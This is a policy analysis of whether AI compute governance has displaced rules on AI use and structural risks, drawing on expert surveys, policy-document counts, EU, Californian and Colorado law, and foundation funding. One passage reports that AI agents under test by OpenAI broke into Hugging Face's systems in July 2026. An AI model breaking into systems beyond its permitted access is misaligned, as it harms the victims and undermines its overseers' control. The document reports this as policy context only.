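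Only nine of the 684 documents mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, and only one covers them well. Yet these risks are a technical subject, unlikely to be seen as a rival cause to frontier safety. Hung and colleagues point out that the law on what duties AI agents have to each other, and on who is liable for the harm they do, is still undeveloped. If lawmakers avoid whatever they don't know how to regulate, both multi-agent risks and structural risks would get little coverage even without compute governance.

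This explanation is plausible but untested. It is also compatible with some crowding out, because a subject that is hard to regulate may be the first one dropped when time is short.

### How experts rank the same risks

Thin coverage of structural risks would matter less if those risks were minor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on the same 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw a summary of everyone's answers and could change their own. They estimated each risk's chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, both if governments and companies added no new measures against AI risks and if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

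Without new measures, the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 18.0% for concentration of power. The three are nearly tied, since their 95% intervals overlap heavily (the interval for concentration of power is 12.1% to 24.8%). The next table compares the estimates under pragmatic efforts with the federal documents.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe despite pragmatic efforts | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
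|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 18.0% | 5.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 12% | 16.4% | 7.0% |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Concentration of power | 11% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Inequality and job quality | 11% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 36.7% | 6.0% |

The mismatch between expert concern and policy coverage is largest for concentration of power. Experts consider it about as serious a risk as dangerous capabilities, but federal documents mention it about one sixth as often. Only one document covers it well, compared with 40 for dangerous capabilities. This is evidence of neglect, but the neglect could have causes other than compute governance crowding out work on the risk.

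The estimates have several problems. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people may overrate the danger they study. The fields were also unevenly represented, with only 34 experts claiming expertise in environmental harm and 120 in dangerous capabilities. In a separate question, all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, which avoided the problem of rating only their own fields. Concentration of power came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind cyberattacks and weapons at 26.8%. The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general, because some members nominated themselves. Earlier research has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do.

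The study also has a broad definition of "catastrophe", which includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Years of job losses could count, whereas California's definition requires a single incident. Because a structural risk can be catastrophic under the study's definition, the panel's answers don't fit neatly into the two sides of the crowding-out debate.

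The experts also didn't judge which measures would work. A government might sensibly write more about a danger it knows how to reduce than about an equally serious one it doesn't, so the gap between the ranking and the documents doesn't prove that federal priorities are wrong.

Compute appears in the study mainly as a cause of structural risk. The experts thought that risks such as concentration of power would persist despite pragmatic efforts, partly because of economies of scale in compute. The study concludes that safeguards on individual models can't solve such problems, which call for competition policy and labour protections. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to infrastructure providers, which include compute suppliers.

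Hung and colleagues use another part of the survey, in which the experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk from 1 to 5. They convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Finance got the top rating of 5 for fraud, but only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance. The gap is

(5 − 1) / 4 − 0.20 = 0.80.

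Hung and colleagues then combine each sector's 24 gaps by taking the square root of the average squared gap. Finance has the largest combined gap. But its gap for fraud would reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would want. Squaring also hides whether a sector got too little attention or too much. They therefore treat the result as a rough ranking of sectors, not a measure of missing regulation.

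### Other counts of AI policy

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), the pilot for this mapping work, covered more than 950 AGORA documents. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and devaluation of human effort had the least coverage. The same three had the least coverage in a later map of more than 1,000 documents, based on AGORA as of 23 March 2026, followed by concentration of power and environmental harm. The agreement between the maps is limited confirmation because both used largely the same documents and the same language model, Claude. If Claude regularly misses concerns about power, both maps will understate how often documents cover them.

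One analyst scored 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on each category of risk from 0 to 3, where 3 meant specific provisions backed by enforcement. The documents included the EU AI Act, the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit and Anthropic's safety policy. Economic and systemic risks again came last, with an average of 0.30. Alignment and control, the category that includes AI pursuing its own goals, came first with 1.04, whereas federal documents rarely mention that risk.

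The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. The analyst picked them partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and company policies raised the score for alignment. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 0.3 on economic and systemic risks. The idea that policy covers catastrophic risk more than structural risk therefore fits documents about frontier models better than American federal policy as a whole. Even in those documents, companies have an obvious reason, unrelated to compute governance, to avoid writing rules against their own market power.

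### What the federal count leaves out

AGORA collects documents that deal directly with AI and usually leaves out general laws, even when they apply to AI. This omission matters for finance and health care, which have many rules that never mention AI, and even more for structural risk, because many of the remedies are general laws. A stronger merger law could limit the power of AI companies, and a more generous unemployment system could help people who lose their jobs to AI. Neither would add to the count unless its text dealt with AI. The federal government therefore does more work on structural risk than the table shows, but nobody has measured how much more.

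A narrow count can also miss interest elsewhere. By early 2026, a third of speeches on AI in the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied dealt with work, while only 5.3% of the federal documents mention inequality or job quality as an AI risk. Definitions explain part of the difference. A speech in favour of retraining counts as a speech about work, but a retraining bill that doesn't mention AI making jobs worse would not count as covering the risk.

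Every document also has equal weight. A major executive order counts as much as a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible research priority. A proposal that died in committee counts as much as a law, so the totals show what people in government wrote about rather than what the government did.

Most importantly for the crowding-out claim, Hung and colleagues report only totals for six years of documents, not a trend. Those totals would look the same whether structural risk had always been a minor subject, had been growing, or had drawn a burst of interest that ended when the first compute threshold appeared.

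### A test that could detect displacement

A better test would compare coverage before and after compute rules arrived, though other events complicate that comparison in the federal record. The compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. If it crowded out structural work, such work should have fallen after the order was issued and recovered after it was revoked. But ChatGPT had come out less than a year before the order, and the revocation came with a change of president. Either event could have changed what Congress and the agencies wrote about AI.

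State legislatures offer a way round this, because some took up compute thresholds and others didn't. A researcher could record when each legislature first considered a threshold and count its bills on structural risk in the years before and after. The estimated effect is the change in legislatures with compute bills minus the change in similar legislatures without them. Suppose the first group went from 8 structural bills a year to 11, while the second went from 8 to 14. The estimate would be

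(11 − 8) − (14 − 8) = −3.

Compute would then have crowded out three structural bills a year, even though the number of such bills rose.

This comparison works only if the number of structural bills would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the compute bills. The researcher could check whether it did so in earlier years. Even so, a legislature that considers a compute threshold probably has a growing interest in AI of every kind. Its structural bills would then have risen faster than elsewhere even without the compute bill, which could hide real crowding out.

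Hung and colleagues selected documents by the date of their last major activity, so a bill written before a compute rule could be grouped with later documents. The researcher should use the date of introduction, compare the number of bills instead of their shares, and include general labour and competition bills. The MIT map already tags documents that mention a compute threshold, which would help to find when compute rules began.

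Federal documents alone would be too few to show a drop in attention. The 21 that mention concentration of power average about 3.5 a year. If such documents appeared at random at that steady rate, about one year in seven would have one or none, even if the government's interest hadn't changed. There was only one case of good coverage in six years, so there was almost no good coverage to crowd out.

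## Whether laws triggered by compute have displaced rules on use

The histories of individual laws can show some of what happened to a bill on hiring software after legislators took up training compute, which a count of documents cannot. If compute rules displace use-based rules, the use-based rules should stall or shrink where compute rules advance, and the people involved should give some sign that one came at the expense of the other.

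### Washington revoked both kinds of rule together

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained both rules triggered by compute and rules on use. It required companies to report the largest training runs. In the same order, President Biden told the Labor Department to publish principles for employers that use AI. He asked for work on privacy and for guidance against discrimination by automated tools in tenant screening, public benefits and hiring by federal contractors. He also encouraged regulators to act against concentrated control of key inputs to AI, which is a structural concern by almost any definition.

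Both parts moved forward during 2024. The Labor Department published its principles in May and a longer set of best practices in October, both voluntary. In September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Different departments handled the two parts, so neither had to wait for the other.

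Structural work mostly shrank after the reporting duty ended, because the revocation also ended the order's provisions on labour, civil rights and competition. If the duty had been holding that work back, the work should have grown. Some of it continued in other forms. In April 2025 the White House kept a requirement that federal agencies assess the AI systems they use in decisions with serious effects on people. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on statistical agencies to study how AI affects the labour market.

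But the administration then turned against use-based rules in the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. He argued that state laws against algorithmic discrimination threaten American competitiveness and force developers to take race and sex into account. In late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met him in Washington to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

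This is weak evidence about crowding out, since the presidency changed hands on the day the reporting duty ended. But it shows that a government hostile to regulation can remove both kinds of rule at once, so work on structural risk can decline for reasons unrelated to compute governance.

### Most American compute policy has other aims

The revocation left most American compute policy in place because most of it never depended on the order. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing the country's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. These controls depend on how powerful a chip is, not on how much computation anyone uses to train a particular model.

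A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that combined chip controls with a training-compute threshold. The rule limited chip exports to most of the world and restricted the export of certain advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Since then, commercial aims have become more visible. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. That share seems hard to explain as a precaution against catastrophe. In August 2025 the government had turned its support for the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

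Rivalry with China can also make it look as if compute policy has crowded out use-based rules when it hasn't. The rivalry gives officials a reason both to restrict chip exports and to oppose any domestic rule that might slow American companies. Chip controls could then tighten while rules on hiring software disappeared, without either affecting the other.

### Europe kept its model rules and postponed its use rules

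The European record looks more like displacement. The AI Act originally scheduled two changes for 2 August 2026. The European Commission would gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, whose heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit and policing.

The Commission got its power on schedule, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force and postponed the high-risk requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the legal position in November 2026.

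| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

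For some systems, the delay will last beyond the new starting date. The high-risk requirements don't apply to a type of system that was on the market before that date, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool in March 2027. Under the old timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first day. Now the company can keep selling the same tool to private employers after December 2027 without complying. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, but postponing the date has increased the number of exempt systems.

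In the recitals at the start of the Omnibus, EU legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Companies can use the standards to show that they comply, so without them compliance would cost more. The European Commission had cited the same problems when it proposed the delay. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that both industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready.

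The rules on models could keep to their timetable because the Commission alone enforces them and developers had a Code of Practice to follow from July 2025. The rules on high-risk systems needed authorities in 27 countries and standards from outside bodies. The Commission asked those bodies to start work in May 2023, before negotiators agreed on a compute threshold. The staff who supervise frontier models were never responsible for drafting the standards.

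Guidance is different because the Commission writes it. The Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Its AI Office had spent much of the previous year on the rules for general-purpose models, so the high-risk guidance could have been late because the office was short of staff. That would be crowding out in the ordinary sense, but it could explain only part of the overall delay, since the standards and national authorities were also late.

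### What the lobbyists asked for

The official reasons may be incomplete. *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the Commission had publicly insisted it would not delay the AI Act. It links the change to intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. The Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025) also describes opposition to Europe's technology rules from business and the US government, and quotes a Commission official's reply that "simplification is not deregulation".

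*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposal with what the companies had requested. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, had asked for the high-risk requirements to start at least 12 months after the relevant standards appeared. CCIA, another industry association, wanted to delay the AI Act's implementation, and Meta wanted to pause both its implementation and its enforcement. The report puts the digital industry's lobbying budget at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023.

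The campaign groups oppose the Omnibus, and a match between a request and a proposal doesn't prove that the request caused the proposal. The requests are still useful evidence about displacement. If companies had offered to accept strict model rules in return for looser rules on use, they would have asked for relief only from the high-risk requirements. DigitalEurope's request fits that pattern, but CCIA and Meta asked for relief from the whole Act.

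Lobbying therefore explains the pressure for a delay better than it explains why only the use-based rules were delayed. The model rules had applied to developers since August 2025, so a pause would have meant suspending law already in force, while the high-risk rules had yet to take effect.

The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. DigitalEurope had asked for a starting date that depended on the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so late standards will not automatically bring another extension. The Commission had proposed to end the registration of systems that companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk, but the final law keeps it and simplifies what companies must submit.

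People who think the Act regulates too much are also unhappy with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules are excessive and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Campaigners and critics of regulation disagree about whether the delay went too far, but both treat it as a dispute over the burden on business, and neither group attributes it to the EU's attention to frontier models.

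Rules on models came closer to harming rules on use during the negotiations over the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use and had no compute threshold. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. The dispute endangered the whole Act, including its high-risk rules. The next month, negotiators reached a deal that included both the high-risk rules and binding rules for foundation models.

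The Omnibus also added a use-based rule. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The harm is easy to see and has identifiable victims, which may help explain why legislators hurried this rule while postponing the others.

A future conflict over staff between enforcing compute-triggered laws and enforcing rules on use is more plausible than a past one. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the AI Office now supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The same office oversees frontier models, so it will oversee more of their uses too. Legislators wrote in the Omnibus that the Commission should give the office enough staff and money, but they left the amount to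 the budget process.

### California's vetoes went both ways

California is the best place to check whether laws triggered by compute have displaced rules on use, because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on bills of both kinds over three successive years.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have used a compute threshold to regulate frontier models. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting. Critics of compute thresholds make much the same argument, so a concern about use helped to stop a compute rule. That month he also signed SB 1120, which prevents health insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to AI alone.

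Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier law, in September 2025. In October he vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill on AI in the workplace, objecting that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. Signing one and vetoing the other looks like displacement, but California still gained new use-based rules that year, when its civil rights regulators' rules on discrimination by automated employment tools took effect on 1 October.

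In 2026 the Governor of California signed both frontier-related and workplace laws. On 9 September he approved SB 813, which sets criteria for officially recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. On 30 September he signed a package of laws on AI at work. The Governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the package as building on a May 2026 executive order meant to prepare workers and businesses for disruption by AI.

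The table shows what makes each law apply. SB 53 is the only one of these Californian laws with a compute threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditing an AI system's compliance with state law, or seeking official recognition as a verifier | Auditors must register by 2029 |
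| SB 947, the new No Robo Bosses Act | Using an automated system to discipline or fire employees | July 2027 |
| SB 951 | Large layoffs caused wholly or substantially by automation | January 2027 |
| AB 1883 | Using certain AI surveillance tools at work | January 2027 |

The auditing laws could support rules of either kind. An auditor might check a frontier developer's compliance with SB 53 or an employer's compliance with SB 947. But neither law requires anyone to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. A company might still want one because it can help reduce legal liability.

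Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must check the result against other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer must give the employee written notice. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily", which could lead to lawsuits. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

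This protects people from careless dismissal by software, but a company can still replace its whole workforce with AI if a manager approves each decision. SB 951 comes closer to addressing structural risk. It requires an employer that announces a large layoff caused by automation to state how many people will lose their jobs, in which occupations and places, which tasks it is automating, and with what type of technology. The state will publish summaries. Kulveit and colleagues proposed this general kind of measurement.

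The published numbers will be too low, however, because California's layoff law applies only to larger workplaces, generally when they lose at least 50 jobs within 30 days. A company that stops replacing people who leave could shrink by the same amount over two years without filing a notice.

Legislators have limited time, but two in California have written both bills on auditing AI developers and rules on use, which suggests there is no strict division of labour. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* names Jerry McNerney as the author of one auditing bill, SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as the author of another, AB 1405. McNerney had also written the workplace bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, and Bauer-Kahan had written a bill that year on automated decisions in employment, housing and credit.

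Newsom vetoed a broad frontier bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later, then did the same with the workplace bills. The breadth of a bill predicts his decisions better than its subject does.

The supporters and opponents also differed. The state's union federation sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to it. OpenAI supported the auditing laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a few rich developers, but a rule on firing affects employers throughout the state. Rules on use will therefore tend to meet broader opposition, even where no compute rule exists.

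New York adopted the two kinds of rule in the opposite order, starting with the rule on use. New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The state's frontier law, the RAISE Act, followed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with similar compute and revenue thresholds. The city's hiring rule remained in effect.

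### Colorado's use-based law fell without a compute rule

Colorado provides the strongest evidence for another cause. In May 2024 it passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law, which was triggered by use. The law would have required developers and users of AI systems that substantially influenced decisions about jobs, loans, education or health care to guard against discrimination. The legislature repealed the law before it took effect, even though Colorado had no training-compute threshold that could have competed with it.

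Governor Jared Polis asked the legislature to revisit the law even as he signed it, and legislators spent two years deadlocked over changes, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Businesses called the law unworkable. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first such intervention against a state AI law. Polis signed the repeal and a replacement on 14 May. Mondaq considers the change a likely response to this pressure.

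The replacement still depends on use. It applies when automated technology materially influences a decision in one of seven areas, including employment, housing and insurance. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what Colorado dropped:

- the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination
- risk management programmes for organisations that use the technology
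- annual impact assessments
- reports of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days

People affected by a decision will get notice that a system is in use, an explanation if the result goes against them, and a chance to correct false data and ask for human review, which is required only as far as it is commercially reasonable. These rights help an individual who loses a job or a loan. The old impact assessments might have revealed patterns across thousands of people, which matter more for structural risk.

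The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily bars the attorney general from starting enforcement. Colorado also left the term "artificial intelligence" out of its definition of the technology, according to Mondaq to keep the measure from being labelled an AI law. Federal hostility to AI regulation thus affected even the wording of a rule on hiring and lending.

### After the agent incidents of 2026

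In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the break-in was a single event with a known victim, it could easily have shifted lawmakers' attention toward catastrophic risks and away from AI's effects on work.

California made some movement in that direction. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward some deadlines in the auditing laws by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". He appointed experts to recommend ways of strengthening the state's safety laws.

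But the legislature still passed the workplace bills, along with the auditing bills, in the session that ended on 31 August, more than a month after the break-in. Newsom signed SB 947 twelve days after his executive order. On the same day he signed a law that requires gene synthesis companies to check their customers and the genetic material they order. That law is a precaution against catastrophe, but it has no compute threshold.

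The incident can't have prompted the auditing bills either, because McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced them in February 2025, but it may have made them easier to pass. By August, though, the workplace bills were also near the end of the process, when a sudden shift in priorities is least likely to stop a bill. The 2027 session will be a better test, since legislators will choose its subjects after the incidents. A researcher could compare the hours of hearings on employment and on loss of control before and after July 2026.

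### Which explanation fits the sequences

Displacement predicts that use-based rules will lose ground where rules on frontier models gain it. Two of the six episodes below have that pattern.

| Episode | Frontier or compute rule | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Vetoed | Signed, for health insurers |
| US federal government, January 2025 | Revoked | Revoked |
| California, autumn 2025 | Signed | Workplace bill vetoed; regulators' rules took effect |
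| Colorado, May 2026 | None in force | Repealed and replaced with a weaker law |
| EU, summer 2026 | Continued on schedule | Postponed |
| California, September 2026 | Auditing laws added | Signed, in a narrower form |

Even in the two cases that fit the displacement explanation, other causes are easier to document. In the EU, standards were late and lobbying was heavy, and in California, Newsom objected to the breadth of the workplace bill. Industry pressure also explains what happened in Colorado, which displacement by a compute law can't explain. Deregulation explains the federal revocation, and competition with China helped to justify it. Meta similarly cited the fear of falling behind in a global race when it asked for a pause in the European law.

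Six episodes are too few to rule out a smaller effect. Colorado might have kept more of its law if national advocacy groups had spent less time on frontier models, and the EU's guidance might have arrived sooner. Nothing in the bargaining described here shows that a legislator gave up a use-based rule to get a compute rule, but such trades often leave no public record.

A national law could still openly displace rules on use. OpenAI responded to California's auditing laws by urging Congress to adopt mandatory requirements based on what models can do. The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws that conflict with it. That idea has faced strong resistance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. If Congress combined safety duties for frontier developers with such a ban, the deal could eliminate California's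 rule on firing and Colorado's notices.

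## Where money and staff have gone

Money is the easiest scarce resource to track, at least on one side, because foundations publish many of their grants, while legislators rarely record what they gave up to pass a bill. Hardly any of the published figures isolate compute governance, so most comparisons below are between work on AI ethics and work on catastrophic risk in general.

### Grants to the critics since 2019

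The analyst who checked the distraction argument against search data in late 2023 also compiled a list of grants made by Ford and MacArthur, two large American foundations that support AI ethics groups. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.21 million in 2019 and $0.20 million in 2020. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, it approved $1.33 million.

The Ford Foundation's own page confirms the 2023 grant, titled *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*, and the foundation approved another under the same title in October 2025. Ford also funded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does research with marginalised communities, through *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* in 2023 and *General Support* in 2025. DAIR also received money from the MacArthur Foundation in 2025, listed under *The Distributed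 Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*.

The grants run for different lengths of time, so the table also gives an average per year.

| Grant | Approved | Amount | Period | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the League | 2021 | $0.57M | 5 years | $0.11M | 2023 analysis |
| Ford to the League | August 2023 | $1.33M | 3 years | $0.44M | Ford Foundation |
| Ford to the League | October 2025 | $0.71M | 2 years | $0.36M | Ford Foundation |
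| Ford to DAIR | 2021 | $1.00M | 3 years | $0.33M | 2023 analysis |
| Ford to DAIR | August 2023 | $1.10M | 2 years | $0.55M | Ford Foundation |
| Ford to DAIR | April 2025 | $1.25M | 21 months | $0.71M | Ford Foundation |
| MacArthur to DAIR | 2021 | $1.00M | 2 years | $0.50M | 2023 analysis |
| MacArthur to DAIR | 2025 | $0.80M | 22 months | $0.44M | MacArthur Foundation |

Ford's yearly support for DAIR more than doubled between the 2021 and 2025 grants, while MacArthur's fell slightly. (The table leaves out $1 million that Ford gave DAIR for a group of African-language technology companies, recorded as Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*, because it isn't for research or policy.)

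The League's latest grant, of $0.71 million, is harder to interpret because it began in September 2025, ten months before the previous one was due to end, and went through a different host charity. If it replaced the earlier grant, Ford's yearly support fell by a fifth. Ford doesn't state whether the money is new or includes unspent funds from the 2023 grant. If the League spent that grant evenly, about $0.37 million was left when the latest one began, so at least some of the $0.71 million is probably new.

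The AI Now Institute, whose staff have been among the sharpest critics of claims that AI could cause human extinction, received about $1.4 million from the Ford Foundation in November 2025 for roughly a year's work. The two awards, *General support for AI Now's research* and *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*, pay for research on concentrated power in the technology industry, which is a structural subject. The MacArthur Foundation then added $2 million for the institute's work on national security and AI, according to the foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

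### Two large pledges

On 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* presents the money as a collective contribution to a new initiative, while MacArthur's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the foundations as "already investing" that amount. Some of the money therefore predated the announcement, so the $200 million figure doesn't measure how much the foundations' giving rose.

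Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, made a larger commitment in October 2025, when they launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years (Broadband Breakfast, *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort*, 2025). That averages $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, labour and security as the subjects, but gives no budget for each. The total combines a shared fund with grants that each foundation makes on its own.

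Spending from the shared fund has started slowly. The Ford Foundation's press release *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, which the Mellon Foundation dates to 12 May 2026, covers $8 million for named organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call. AI Now, DAIR and TechEquity, which campaigns on the economic effects of the technology industry, each received $500,000. Other grants of the same size went to projects on journalism, universities and preserving memory through art and technology.

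Only a small part of this money is clearly for structural risk. MacArthur's own $10 million in support of Humanity AI is split into eight grants, one of which, $1 million to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, pays specifically for measuring how AI affects the economy and workers. Funding for AI ethics could rise and leave research on gradual disempowerment no better funded than before.

The grants are evidence against the strongest form of the distraction argument, in which the critics lose their funding. They can't rule out a weaker form, since Ford might have given DAIR even more if nobody had warned about extinction.

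### What the safety funders disclose

The dominant funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in grants in 2025 across all its causes, which include malaria, housing and farm animals. Funding for technical AI safety (research on making AI systems behave as intended) rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter gives no figure for AI governance.

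The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient gave a total of about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. If the two figures are comparable, about $243 million went to everything else, including governance and training programmes. The share of that money that paid for work on chips is unknown.

In 2022 the funder recommended a grant specifically for compute governance, $50,532 for a workshop at the Centre for the Governance of AI on ideas that could reduce existential risk. The description comes from Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a database entry marked as having failed a source check. Even if the amount is right, it is weak evidence of total spending, because general grants to research institutes can also pay for compute specialists.

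Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered six subject areas. One was "technical AI governance", which listed compute governance as one of several examples, alongside model evaluations and protecting models from theft. The legal area included liability and antitrust, so an applicant could have proposed a competition remedy. But the call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A study of how AI monopolies might permanently weaken democracy could have qualified, while one on cloud switching fees probably couldn't. If structural work loses out under this rule, the reason is the funder's focus on catastrophe, and removing compute governance from the list would not change that.

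The next two largest safety funders in the *Bulletin*'s figures for 2025 are Longview Philanthropy ($60 million), which advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($35 million). The fund gets its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include certifying data centres and building controls into AI hardware. Tallinn also wants liability laws and labelling requirements, and the *Bulletin* doesn't break down the $35 million by priority.

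Together the three gave about $495 million, nearly five times Humanity AI's planned yearly average. Because safety funding is growing quickly, the critics' share of all philanthropic money for AI may have fallen even where their income rose. Crowding out could explain little of any such fall, because the two sides mostly have different donors. Moskovitz, for example, would be unlikely to give to DAIR if he stopped funding AI safety.

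There is at least one overlap. The Packard Foundation, a founding member of Humanity AI, has also given $450,000 for meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the latest $150,000, from 2026, under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". That money could plausibly have gone to structural work instead. But it is tiny beside $500 million, and the meetings are about AI safety in general.

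### What government budgets can show

DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and then plans £60 million a year until 2029/30, a 9% cut before inflation. The institute mainly tests models, so its budget measures spending on frontier safety work, very little of which needs to involve chips.

The AI Security Institute also funds some work that resembles work on structural risk. *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting systems such as financial markets, health care and transport as they adopt AI. The grants total at most £4 million, about 6% of the institute's 2025/26 budget if it paid them all that year. They cover disruption to important services, but not most questions about wages or who holds power. The institute's own staff may do more on these subjects, but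 DSIT's table gives only a single figure for the whole organisation.

The US Commerce Department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits on chip exports. The bureau also polices exports unrelated to AI, so its total budget would be a poor measure of compute governance. A fair comparison would count only the bureau's spending on chip controls and the labour agencies' spending on AI.

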